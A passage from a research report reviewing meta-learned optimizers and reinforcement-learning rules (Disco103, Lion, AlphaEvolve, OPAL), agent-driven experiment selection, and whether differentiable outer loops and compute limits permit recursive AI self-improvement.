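Some of what the agents learned to predict has no counterpart in standard algorithms. Their predictions captured upcoming events, such as large rewards, and how varied the agents' actions would soon be. This is stronger evidence that gradients can find new principles than most of the behaviour researchers have explained in learned optimizers, though people still chose the form of the targets and the information the network received.

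### Independent tests of Disco103

DeepMind released Disco103's weights, so others can test it in conditions the original benchmarks didn't cover. In September, Luo ran it on small games where one factor could be changed at a time (*Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, 2026).

Multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't change which actions are best, but it can disrupt learning. In Catch, a simple game of catching falling balls with a paddle, Disco103 worked well with multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. The meta-network keeps a memory throughout an agent's training, and resetting this memory to zero after every update narrowed the range to between 1 and 1,000. The memory therefore seems to help the rule adjust to very small rewards in Catch, although resetting it didn't change the range in a simplified Breakout.

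Another test reversed the controls midway through training. Disco103 at first seemed to adapt much better than DQN, an older hand-designed algorithm, leading by 0.516 in average score after the switch. But both methods learn from stored past experience, and their stores had different capacities. With equal capacities, Disco103 trailed by 0.090, and when Luo emptied the store at the switch, it trailed by 0.315. The apparent advantage came from how quickly old experience was replaced, rather than from the discovered rule.

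Disco103 was also no better at exploring than the older methods. In DeepSea, an agent must make the right choice at every step to reach the only worthwhile reward, so each added step halves the chance of reaching it by luck. Disco103 solved the 12-step version in 12 of 15 runs, and A2C and DQN each solved it in 11. None of the three was reliable on longer versions. In games that never restart, Disco103 beat DQN 0.939 to 0.769 in a continuous version of Catch but lost 0.731 to 0.964 in a tracking task.

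These games are much simpler than the ones Disco103 was built for, so results from them can't refute its benchmark results. But they show that a good average score across benchmarks doesn't always show which part of a system produced it.

In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used Disco103 to train agents alongside partners that were also learning. Disco103 had been trained only on single agents, whose environments didn't change in response to their learning. To separate each agent's progress from its partner's, they tested all four pairings of the agents' initial and trained versions.

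In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.066 during training. But when the trained Disco103 agent played with its partner's initial version, the score was 0.119 lower than before training. The team improved because the partner learned and the two adapted to each other, while the agent itself got slightly worse. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a strong hand-designed method for teams, both with its original partner and with unfamiliar ones.

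In a simulation of robots that shelter one another from the wind, Disco103 performed much better when its partner learned from their shared experience. Its average score then stayed around 0.3. When the partner learned from separate experience, the score was −0.17 with no sheltering effect and fell to −0.49 as the effect grew stronger.

The result was more favourable in Overcooked, where two cooks share a cramped kitchen. MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, and they blocked or collided with unfamiliar partners 28% of the time. Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and blocked or collided with them 13% of the time. The Disco103 agents seem to have relied less on habits that only their training partners shared.

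### Random games as training material

Both LPG and DiscoRL improved with more varied environments, so the choice of environments is a design decision that the outer loop does not optimize. People chose 15 toy worlds for LPG and 103 existing games for DiscoRL. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) partly automated the choice for LPG. Its method, GROOVE, adapts a sequence of grid worlds during training based on how far the learned rule falls short of a reference algorithm.

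Gaspard tried to remove human-designed games altogether. In GREMLIN, a network with random weights determines how each game responds to actions. Half of the reward depends on matching a random strategy, and the other half on a random score for the resulting situation. Gaspard kept only games in which DQN-style agents learned to beat simple action patterns, then used 16 of these games to train a new rule with DiscoRL's procedure.

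On four random games that the rule had not been trained on, its agents closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. The table shows average scores on six games designed by people, after four million steps of training. Higher is better in every row, including Acrobot, where scores are negative.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
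| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN's rule beat the untrained rule on all six games, so training on random games can improve a rule's performance on real ones. But it scored below DQN on all six, and its results were erratic. In Space Invaders, three of its five agents scored above 270 and the other two scored 19 and 34.

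Disco103 also lost to DQN on four of the six games. The conditions were very different from those of its original tests, because these agents were small, trained briefly and read the Atari machine's memory instead of the screen.

Gaspard used about 225 million steps for discovery, roughly 150 times fewer than Disco57 needed, and ran it only once. The random games were also short and gave a reward at every step, whereas an agent in Acrobot must build up momentum for a long time before its actions bring any benefit. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it is unclear whether more training on such games would produce a competitive rule or people would first have to design better games.

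## Evolution, AI agents and gradients as rival outer loops

DiscoRL's outer loop could adjust every weight of its meta-network, but people had already chosen the network's inputs and the kind of targets it would produce. All gradient-based outer loops have a similar limit. If *A*(*z*) is the model that training produces from the meta-parameters *z*, gradient descent can change *z* but not *A*. Evolutionary search over programs can rewrite *A* itself, and so can AI agents that propose experiments, run them and interpret the results.

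### What a gradient cannot add

Suppose the courier firm's prices depend on distance as well as weight. The rule price = *w* × kilograms ignores distance, and changing the strength of the penalty won't fix that. Somebody has to add a second term, *c* × kilometres, before gradient descent can start with *c* = 0 and find a good value.

A learned optimizer has the same kind of boundary: Celo2 can't start recording a statistic that nobody included in its inputs.

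*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much such a boundary can matter by comparing two evolutionary searches for a better optimizer, both starting from AdamW. One could change only AdamW's constants, such as its momentum coefficients, while the other could rewrite the whole program. The search over constants did much worse, even with four times as much compute. A gradient might have tuned the constants more efficiently, but AdamW has only a few of them, so the restricted space was probably the main problem.

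### Evolving an optimizer

The search that could rewrite the program led to Lion, an optimizer that developers now use as an alternative to AdamW. Each candidate was a list of statements, and each statement applied one of 45 mathematical functions. The search worked as follows:

1. Fill a population with 1,000 copies of AdamW.
2. Pick two programs at random and copy the better one.
3. Change the copy by inserting a random statement, deleting a statement or altering one of a statement's inputs.
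4. Train a small model with the new program and record its validation result.
5. Add the new program to the population, remove the oldest one and return to step 2.

This loop needs no derivative with respect to the program, so a change can introduce an operation that no earlier version contained. But most changes are useless. When Chen and colleagues tested two million random programs, the best was still clearly worse than AdamW. In the evolutionary search, about 89% of new programs were equivalent to earlier ones and did not need testing, but each search still required testing 20,000 to 30,000 programs. The whole project used about 3,000 TPU chip-days.

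Lion keeps one running average, *m*, for each weight. Leaving out weight decay, it updates a weight with gradient *g* as follows:

- *c* = 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*
- subtract the learning rate from the weight if *c* is positive, and add it if *c* is negative
- *m* = 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

If *m* is 0.02 and *g* is −0.1, *c* is 0.008. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the weight falls by 0.0001, and it would fall by the same amount if *c* were 100 times larger. Lion keeps one average where Adam keeps two, so it saves about 4 GB of memory for a model with a billion weights.

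Each test during the search took at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the training runs that Lion was meant for could be more than 10,000 times larger. Long searches overfitted the small tests, so scores on them kept improving while results on tasks about 500 times larger got worse. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on larger tasks and simplified the one they chose, partly by removing a step that took the arcsine of each gradient.

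Lion raised the accuracy of vision transformers on ImageNet by up to 2%, and Google used it in production to train the model that predicts clicks on its search ads. On some large language datasets, however, the difference from AdamW was not statistically significant.

### Letting a language model write the changes

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses changes written by language models instead of the random changes used in the search that found Lion. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user supplies a description of the problem and a simple initial program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user also typically provides an evaluator that scores each candidate.

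AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs. It shows some of the better ones to a language model, which writes modified versions, and the evaluator runs and scores them. The system then adds only the best working programs to the database (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). To avoid filling the database with near-copies of one solution, AlphaEvolve can evolve separate populations or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short program and the best long one.

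A language model can draw on published research, so it wastes fewer attempts than random editing does. It can also edit any kind of code. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists applications to data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the code for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in training a neural network. But the evaluator has to capture what the user wants. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

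*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source evolutionary coding agent that beat two others, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets. The comparison included no gradient-based methods, so it doesn't show how these agents perform against them.

### A direct comparison in reinforcement learning

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, tested several outer loops on the same problems. They compared five ways of producing part of a learning algorithm:

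- train a neural network to do the job, which they call black-box learning
- train a second network of the same size to copy the first one's outputs
- train a copy with layers half as wide
- search for a formula that reproduces the first network's outputs
- have a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write the code, using the scores of its earlier attempts to improve it.

They left out direct evolution of programs, as in the search for Lion, because testing thousands of programs in simulated environments would take too much compute.

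The algorithms learned on either a simulated four-legged robot or four simplified Atari games. The researchers then tested them on other environments, including different robots and a survival game. The best method depended on which part of the algorithm it had to produce.

The first part was a rule that limits how much an agent's policy can change in one update. The language model started from the rule in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and its versions stayed close to that rule. They did worst in the environments used for development but best in new ones.

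The language model did best in both old and new environments when writing a simple optimizer that used only weights, gradients and momentum. But it failed badly with OPEN, an optimizer with 20 inputs, including the depth of each layer and how inactive its units have become. Many of its programs produced errors, and it couldn't make good use of the extra inputs. The formula search also failed, so only neural networks worked for OPEN.

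For a version of OPEN with a memory, the language model started from Adam and ended with a very similar algorithm, which beat the trained network in new environments. The researchers couldn't test the language model on LPG, the learned rule whose agents make predictions with no predefined meaning, because there was no existing algorithm for it to start from. Copying LPG into another network improved its average results on new games without using more game experience.

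They summarized the practical differences as follows:

| Method | Experience needed | Training time | Ease of interpretation | Ability to handle complex algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | High | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Same-size copy | None extra | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Smaller copy | None extra | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Formula | None extra | Medium to slow | Medium | Bad |
| Language model | Low | Fast | Good | Medium |

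The language model needed little experience because this kind of search tests tens of algorithms instead of thousands. But it had an advantage in the tests on new environments, because the researchers had tuned the learning rate of its starting algorithm separately for each environment. They also trained each algorithm only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The study's most important limitation for this report is that it used meta-gradients to train only LPG. It trained the other black-box networks with evolution strategies, which Goldie and colleagues preferred partly because earlier work had found they often produced better algorithms than meta-gradients. The language model couldn't attempt LPG, so the study never compared the language model with meta-gradients on the same problem.

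### Whether agents' algorithms work on new data

An agent that tests many ideas on the same few datasets can overfit them, just as the search for Lion overfitted its small tasks. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen to measure this overfitting. Each task gives an agent some datasets for development and hides others for the final test. It also specifies which parts of the training code the agent may write, such as the loss function or the optimizer. Combining these choices across 14 areas of machine learning gives about 99 billion possible tasks.

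They tested three open-weight language models on a fixed selection of these tasks. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced working code in 71% of attempts when it had to write one part of the algorithm, but in only 41% when it had to write every part. Common causes of failure were syntax errors and code that assumed all data had the same dimensions as the development data.

The researchers rated the algorithms with Elo, a chess rating system in which a larger lead means a higher chance of winning. On the development data, standard human-designed algorithms led DeepSeek's by 98 points, enough to win 64% of comparisons. On the hidden data, they led by 146 points, enough to win 70%. Their lead over Devstral 2's algorithms also widened, but their lead over GPT-OSS 120B's narrowed, so the evidence of overfitting is mixed. All three models are well behind the strongest ones available now, so their frequent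 coding errors are weak evidence of what a current agent can do.

In a second experiment, another language model rewrote DeepSeek's instructions 30 times, using feedback from either one task or 30. Feedback from 30 tasks led to algorithms that performed better on hidden data, even in areas of machine learning that none of the tasks had covered. Like LPG and DiscoRL, agents seem to generalize better after practice on more varied tasks.

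### Choosing experiments better than experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested much stronger agents and separated their choice of experiments from their coding skill. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries it out and reports the results. The model then chooses the next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip or 120 hours in total.

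They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If the expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled more slowly, about every 14.6 months, so much of the recent progress has come from reaching good results sooner.

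An agent can go outside a fixed design space, but in these tasks none went far. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. Most submissions either tuned a known method or combined several, and some changed the structure of a known component. None contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did the human experts' submissions, so 40 chip-hours may be too little to invent one, or these tasks may not require it.

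The tasks also gave quick, reliable feedback, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the model, because the experts could see their scores.

TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose which problems are worth studying. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer by asking models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Its answer key is based on the preferences of experienced researchers, which other researchers agree with only an estimated 77% of the time, so this kind of judgement is hard to measure.

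### Agents that redesign training as it runs

An agent can also work with gradient descent, changing the training procedure while gradient descent trains the model's weights. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) built such a system, OPAL, in *Reactive Optimizers*. A Claude Opus 5.5 agent writes one program to measure what is happening during training and another to update the weights. It can rewrite both at any point in the run, and training can continue while the agent thinks.

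The agent measured whether successive gradients pointed in similar directions, the same signal that hypergradient descent uses to adjust a learning rate. But hypergradient descent can only change the rate, while the agent could also replace the update rule or store some weights more precisely. In one test, the researchers secretly inserted four stretches of random images and labels into the training data. The first two cut accuracy by 50 and 66 percentage points. The agent then wrote and tuned a filter that held back batches with unusually high losses. After that, the third stretch cut accuracy by 12 points and the fourth did not reduce it.

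OPAL's advantage was smaller when somebody had already tuned the recipe. On a small Amharic language model, it reduced the error from 83.48 bits per sentence with the official recipe to 81.11. Trying several learning rates gave 80.89, and OPAL improved this only to 80.73 when it started from the best rate. Bai and colleagues ran most of these experiments once, so such small differences are unreliable.

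The agent started each run with no memory of earlier ones. *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) added an outer agent that studies completed runs and improves a shared set of instructions and code. On three development tasks, five generations of this raised Opus 5.5's average improvement over the original recipes from 10.5 to 14.3 standard deviations of the original results. On six other tasks, its average fell from 5.2 to 4.9. The same instructions and code raised the averages of two weaker agents on those six tasks, GPT-5.5's from −0.4 to 3.1 and GPT-6.1's from 0.8 to 4.3.

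The evolved code transferred poorly without an agent to adapt it. Lu and colleagues applied one of the evolved optimizers unchanged to a vision transformer. The model reached 35% accuracy, compared with 56% for the original recipe. When an agent chose how to use the code, accuracy was about 62%.

In these systems, the agent usually chooses the new settings itself. It could instead add meta-parameters and let a meta-gradient tune them. For example, it might invent a new term for the training loss, with a separate strength for each layer, and one meta-gradient would show how to change all the strengths at once. DASH already uses a gradient to place types of attention that people supplied, and an agent could supply new types. But the published experiments with OPAL and RSI-Opt don't test this approach, and it would work only if the agent wrote training code with useful derivatives.

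### A language model in place of gradient steps

*GradReason* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) went further and let a language model replace some of the gradient descent in the inner loop. The researchers trained small image classifiers for up to 80 epochs, or passes through the training data. After every ten epochs, a language model examined the recent weights and gradients and wrote a program that could replace some of the next ten epochs by calculating new weights without training data. The system kept the new weights only if they did about as well as the old ones on 5,000 validation images.

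Claude Opus 5.5 replaced or skipped 33% of the epochs, and the final models were 0.31 percentage points less accurate on average. The ordinary recipe did about equally well when it was set up from the start for the same smaller number of epochs, so using Claude showed no clear advantage over a shorter training run.

In every run, Opus chose to average recent sets of weights, a known way of cancelling noise. In one case, the current weights gave 84.3% validation accuracy and the average of the last five sets gave 88.7%. Extrapolating the latest change in the weights by another epoch, which resembles an earlier method, reduced accuracy to 48.2%. The benefit of averaging disappeared after the next epoch of ordinary training at a high learning rate, so averaging didn't improve the course of training.

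Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues also tested fixed rules with no language model. A rule that could only extend the weights' latest movement saved 5% of the epochs, while one that could also average the weights saved 25%. The language model was therefore useful for finding a suitable method within a single run, but a simple rule could then apply it. Waiting for the language model made training take 39% longer overall, although this delay would matter less in larger runs.

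### What a fair comparison would need

Meta-gradients provide the most detailed information per training run. For the reward model with 155,577 training preferences, they give one derivative for each preference, while evolution usually gets a single score. An agent can also read loss curves, error messages and measurements of each layer, but it can't work out 155,577 separate effects from them, so it would have to write a general rule for choosing data.

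Agents can partly make up for this with knowledge from outside the run, since an agent that can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to spend compute on running it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The best predictions closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows.

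The resources these approaches need are hard to compare because they depend so much on the project. Evolving Lion, an optimizer, took about 100 chip-months, while discovering Disco103, a reinforcement learning rule, with meta-gradients took about 170. Differences within one approach can be even larger, as between VeLO and Celo2, which were both trained with forms of evolution strategies. An agent such as OPAL needs no separate discovery stage, but a user has to pay for its language model in every run. In one image-generation run, the language model cost $6.42, compared with about $510 for the chips.

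Lion has transferred to larger models better than most learned optimizers, but this doesn't prove that programs generalize better than neural networks. Chen and colleagues suggested that programs might, yet turning a network into a formula rarely helped in the 2025 reinforcement learning comparison. The algorithm a search starts from may matter more. Lion's search began with AdamW, and the language model's most transferable algorithms stayed close to PPO and Adam, which people had already tested on many kinds of problems.

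A fair test would give all three outer loops the same starting algorithm, development tasks and total compute, including the compute used by the language model. It would then measure the results on hidden tasks and larger models. None of these studies runs such a test. DiscoGen could provide much of what one needs, because its code templates also accept algorithms from evolutionary search and trained neural networks.

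## What a differentiable outer loop would mean for AI self-improvement

The complexity brake, the claim that each advance gets harder as a system grows more complex, has little force against the training of weights, because gradient descent needs no theory of what the weights do. Extending that reply to the design of AI takes a longer argument:

1. Gradient descent can improve a model's weights without anyone understanding how the model works.
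2. Developers can make the design of a training run differentiable, so gradient descent can improve the design too.
3. Gradient descent can therefore improve the design without anyone understanding why the new design is better.
4. The complexity brake slows progress only where progress depends on understanding.
5. The brake therefore doesn't slow the design of AI.

Every large language model is evidence for the claim about weights. The claim about the brake fits what Allen and Greaves wrote, though it leaves out the broader worry that improvements of any kind get harder to find. The weakest step is the claim that developers can make design differentiable. They can do this for learning rates, data weights and choices from a list, but not for a kind of layer that nobody has thought of. Even where a derivative exists, a developer needs enough compute to calculate it.

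### The compute for a whole search

At five training runs per exact meta-gradient, a search with 50 outer steps takes 250 runs. That is about four hours for a classifier that trains in a minute, but more than 62 years on the same machines for a language model that trains for three months. Adding machines would not allow the outer steps to run in parallel.

Better engineering would make meta-gradients faster to compute. Engstrom and colleagues explain that a meta-gradient requires a backward pass over a backward pass, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary one and can't yet use the specialized software that speeds up normal training. But even if each meta-gradient took only two training runs, 50 steps would take 100 runs, still far too many for the largest models.

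They suggest using small proxy models instead. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so a model a tenth of the size, trained on a tenth of the data, needs about a hundredth of the compute. The table shows the effect on a search of 250 runs.

| Proxy's size and data, relative to the final model | Compute for the search, in final training runs |
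|---|---|
| Same | 250 |
| 1/10 | 2.5 |
| 1/50 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 0.025 |

The proxy has to be at least 50 times smaller than the final model to keep the search below a tenth of the final run's compute. For a model with a trillion parameters, the proxy can have up to 20 billion, ten times as many as the largest model in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments.

The case for differentiable design therefore depends on whether a design that gradient descent finds on a small model also improves a much larger one. The evidence is patchy. Data weights learned on one reward model still helped a model 14 times larger, but that is well short of a factor of 50. Learned optimizers have transferred across much larger differences in model size, but the best of them performed worse than Muon at 1.3 billion parameters.

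A proxy can also train differently from the model it stands in for. Engstrom and colleagues used a classifier they had altered to make its gradients useful, and computed changes to training images that would damage its accuracy. Training a standard classifier on the same images lowered its accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, compared with about 14 for the altered one. Most of the effect carried over, but the two models were similar in size, and damaging a model is usually easier than improving it.

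Transfer may also depend on understanding. The learned optimizers in *μLO* worked on very wide networks only with a scaling rule that people had derived by analysing how updates add up across a layer, which is a modest theory of why training works. Zhou and colleagues, however, fitted their formula for the learning rate to small runs without having to explain its exponents. The argument holds if measurements like these are enough, but if each new kind of design needs its own theory of scaling, the brake applies to developing that theory.

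### Learning in place of design

The idea that learning systems should learn their own design is older than deep learning. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on systems that learn how to learn since the 1980s. *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993) describes a recurrent network that can read and change all its own weights, including the ones that control the changes, so there is no fixed boundary between the model and its update rule. Schmidhuber derived a gradient-based method for training the network, which showed that such a design was possible in principle, but the method needed a great deal of computation at every step.

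*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed automating the entire process of designing AI. It describes most AI research as a manual approach, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and must eventually combine them. The paper lists dozens of candidate blocks, from convolution to planning algorithms. Combining them may be harder than discovering them, because a block that works well with some blocks can fail with others, and nobody knows how to debug a machine made of dozens of interacting black boxes.

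This is close to the complexity brake, but Clune draws the opposite conclusion from it. If the machine is too complicated for people to assemble, an "AI-generating algorithm" should learn the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training environments. Clune thought, with high uncertainty, that this route was more likely than building AI by hand to produce general AI first.

One of Clune's arguments comes from the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand, then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012, they let networks learn everything from the images. Clune expected machine learning itself to develop similarly, with automatic search replacing hand-designed architectures over the coming "years and decades".

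Seven years later, architecture search by gradient still has limited practical use, and people still design the optimizers for the largest models. The vision example may be a poor guide because the learned features that replaced hand-made detectors are weights. Updating a design takes several training runs, which is far more compute than the single gradient needed to update weights. The history is good evidence for the largely undisputed claim that gradient descent sets weights better than people do.

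Clune's other argument is that evolution, an unintelligent process, has already produced human minds. This shows that design can improve without a designer who understands it, but it is little evidence that anyone has enough computing power to repeat the process. Clune acknowledges that evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation".

The usual objection to such proposals is that people still choose the objective, the search space and the tasks. Clune conceded much of this. He wrote that researchers might have to supply the basic materials, such as the types of artificial neuron, and that learning the algorithm shifts their work from designing algorithms to designing environments. He wanted to automate the design of environments too, but called this the least understood and probably the hardest part of the plan.

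An outer loop that generates environments also needs an objective, and Clune doubts that "become more intelligent" would work as one. Breeding bacteria for their scores on IQ tests would be useless, because every score would be zero until something as clever as a child had evolved. An objective can also mislead. Rewarding engineers for heating food a little faster each year would not have led them to the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. Both problems are serious for a meta-gradient, which is zero where the objective is flat and follows the local slope even where that slope leads away from the goal.

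Writing down a validation loss takes much less understanding than inventing an optimizer, and the learning rule that DiscoRL found using 103 games chosen by people also worked on games outside that set. The need for human choices would slow self-improvement again only if those choices got harder with each generation of models. They might, because a target set has to contain problems that the current model gets wrong, and as models improve, fewer people can write such problems or check the answers.

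### Whether compute limits AI-driven research

AI agents could take over some of these choices, but they would still have to train models to test their ideas. How much this would slow them down depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a laboratory can make up for scarce research compute with more thinking. If it is above 1, a huge number of AI researchers can do without extra chips by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. If it is below 1, they come up with ideas faster than the laboratory can test them.

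Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this number from the staff, salaries and computing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got two opposite answers:

- **Counting all research compute, the elasticity is 2.58.** Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee.
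- **Counting only experiments near the size of the largest models, it is −0.10.** The largest models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than salaries, yet the companies kept paying for them. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and AI multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. Research effort then rises about 35-fold if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.58, and not at all if it is zero.

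Both estimates rest on 27 data points and a crude assumption. Whitfill and Wu applied OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research compute to training compute to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so they warn that the lower estimate could be badly wrong.

Meta-gradients could ease a shortage of compute by getting more information from each experiment, but not if the experiments have to be near frontier scale, where even one meta-gradient takes too much compute. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a term for learning from smaller experiments. If researchers can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. A fixed advantage doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the experiments still have to grow with the frontier models. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the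 results of large models from small ones. The dispute over compute and the case for meta-gradients therefore both depend on how well results from small models transfer to large ones.

Two later papers estimate whether AI research could keep accelerating with no additional chips or staff. Research kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). This requires two returns to both exceed 1. A return above 1 means that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the result. The return for capability, which reflects how fast AI takes over research tasks, is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). The return for efficiency, the research that AI does per unit of compute, is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52).

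Better optimizers and data filters would mainly affect efficiency, which is the largest source of uncertainty. Of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, 85% kept accelerating, compared with none of the slowest fifth. But the model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, and the 49% would probably be lower if it included shortages of compute for experiments and training.

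*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) lists experimental compute among several possible bottlenecks. It calculates that each extra point on a capability index that combines many benchmarks would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Its rough estimate of the actual gain per point since coding agents arrived is 9%, though this has been rising.

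### What Google DeepMind has reported

Evidence from Google is mixed. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

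The two statements are compatible. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI could contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its previous speed. AI may also speed up work that wasn't holding the research back. The News International reports that AI writes over 75% of the laboratory's production code, but that people still have to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Faster coding also doesn't shorten a three-month training run.

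DeepMind has used meta-gradients to discover reinforcement learning rules, but both statements are about AI that assists human researchers, so they are not evidence for or against a differentiable outer loop.

### One-off gains and compounding gains

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion need not follow even if AI does all the research, because each improvement may make the next one harder to find. The outcome depends on how much, if at all, each gain helps to produce further gains.

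Most published gains from meta-gradients are one-off. In its best case, DataRater's filtering saved 46.6% of the compute needed to train a model. A developer can't get the same saving twice, because the first filtering removes the worst text, and DataRater helped little on data that people had already filtered well. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. At that rate, the field matches DataRater's best saving in about eight months.

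A differentiable outer loop does have a route to compounding. Meta-gradients consist mostly of training runs, so anything that makes training cheaper makes the next search cheaper too. Suppose a search of 250 runs halves the compute needed for training. The next search can then do 500 runs for the same compute. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many runs it takes to halve the compute again:

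| Runs needed for each halving, compared with the one before | First halving | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as many | 250 | 188 | 141 |
| Twice as many | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Three times as many | 250 | 375 | 563 |

The last three columns give the compute for each search, measured in multiples of what one training run originally required. Progress accelerates only if the difficulty less than doubles each time. This is the broader form of the complexity brake. Gradients don't remove it, because they reduce the compute each search needs but don't determine how fast the searches get harder.

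The calculation also assumes that the models in the search stay the same size. Developers usually put the compute they save into larger models, and a proxy that has to grow with them never takes less compute to train. Whitfill and Wu similarly argue that better algorithms don't let a laboratory run more near-frontier experiments, because they increase the effective compute for research and for the final model by the same factor. For the calculation to hold, small proxies would have to remain good guides to larger and larger models.

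If the outer loop produces a learning rule, that rule must also work on the outer loop's own problem. VeLO failed at this, and the learned optimizers that trained one another in 2021 succeeded only on a fixed set of tasks.

Finally, people or AI agents would have to keep giving the loop new kinds of layer, loss and update rule to differentiate. With a fixed list of meta-parameters, gradient descent approaches the best settings it can reach and the gains shrink towards zero, however little compute the search takes. Cunningham and colleagues warn of this kind of bottleneck, in which AI gets rapidly better at some forms of optimization but not at every kind of improvement the loop depends on.
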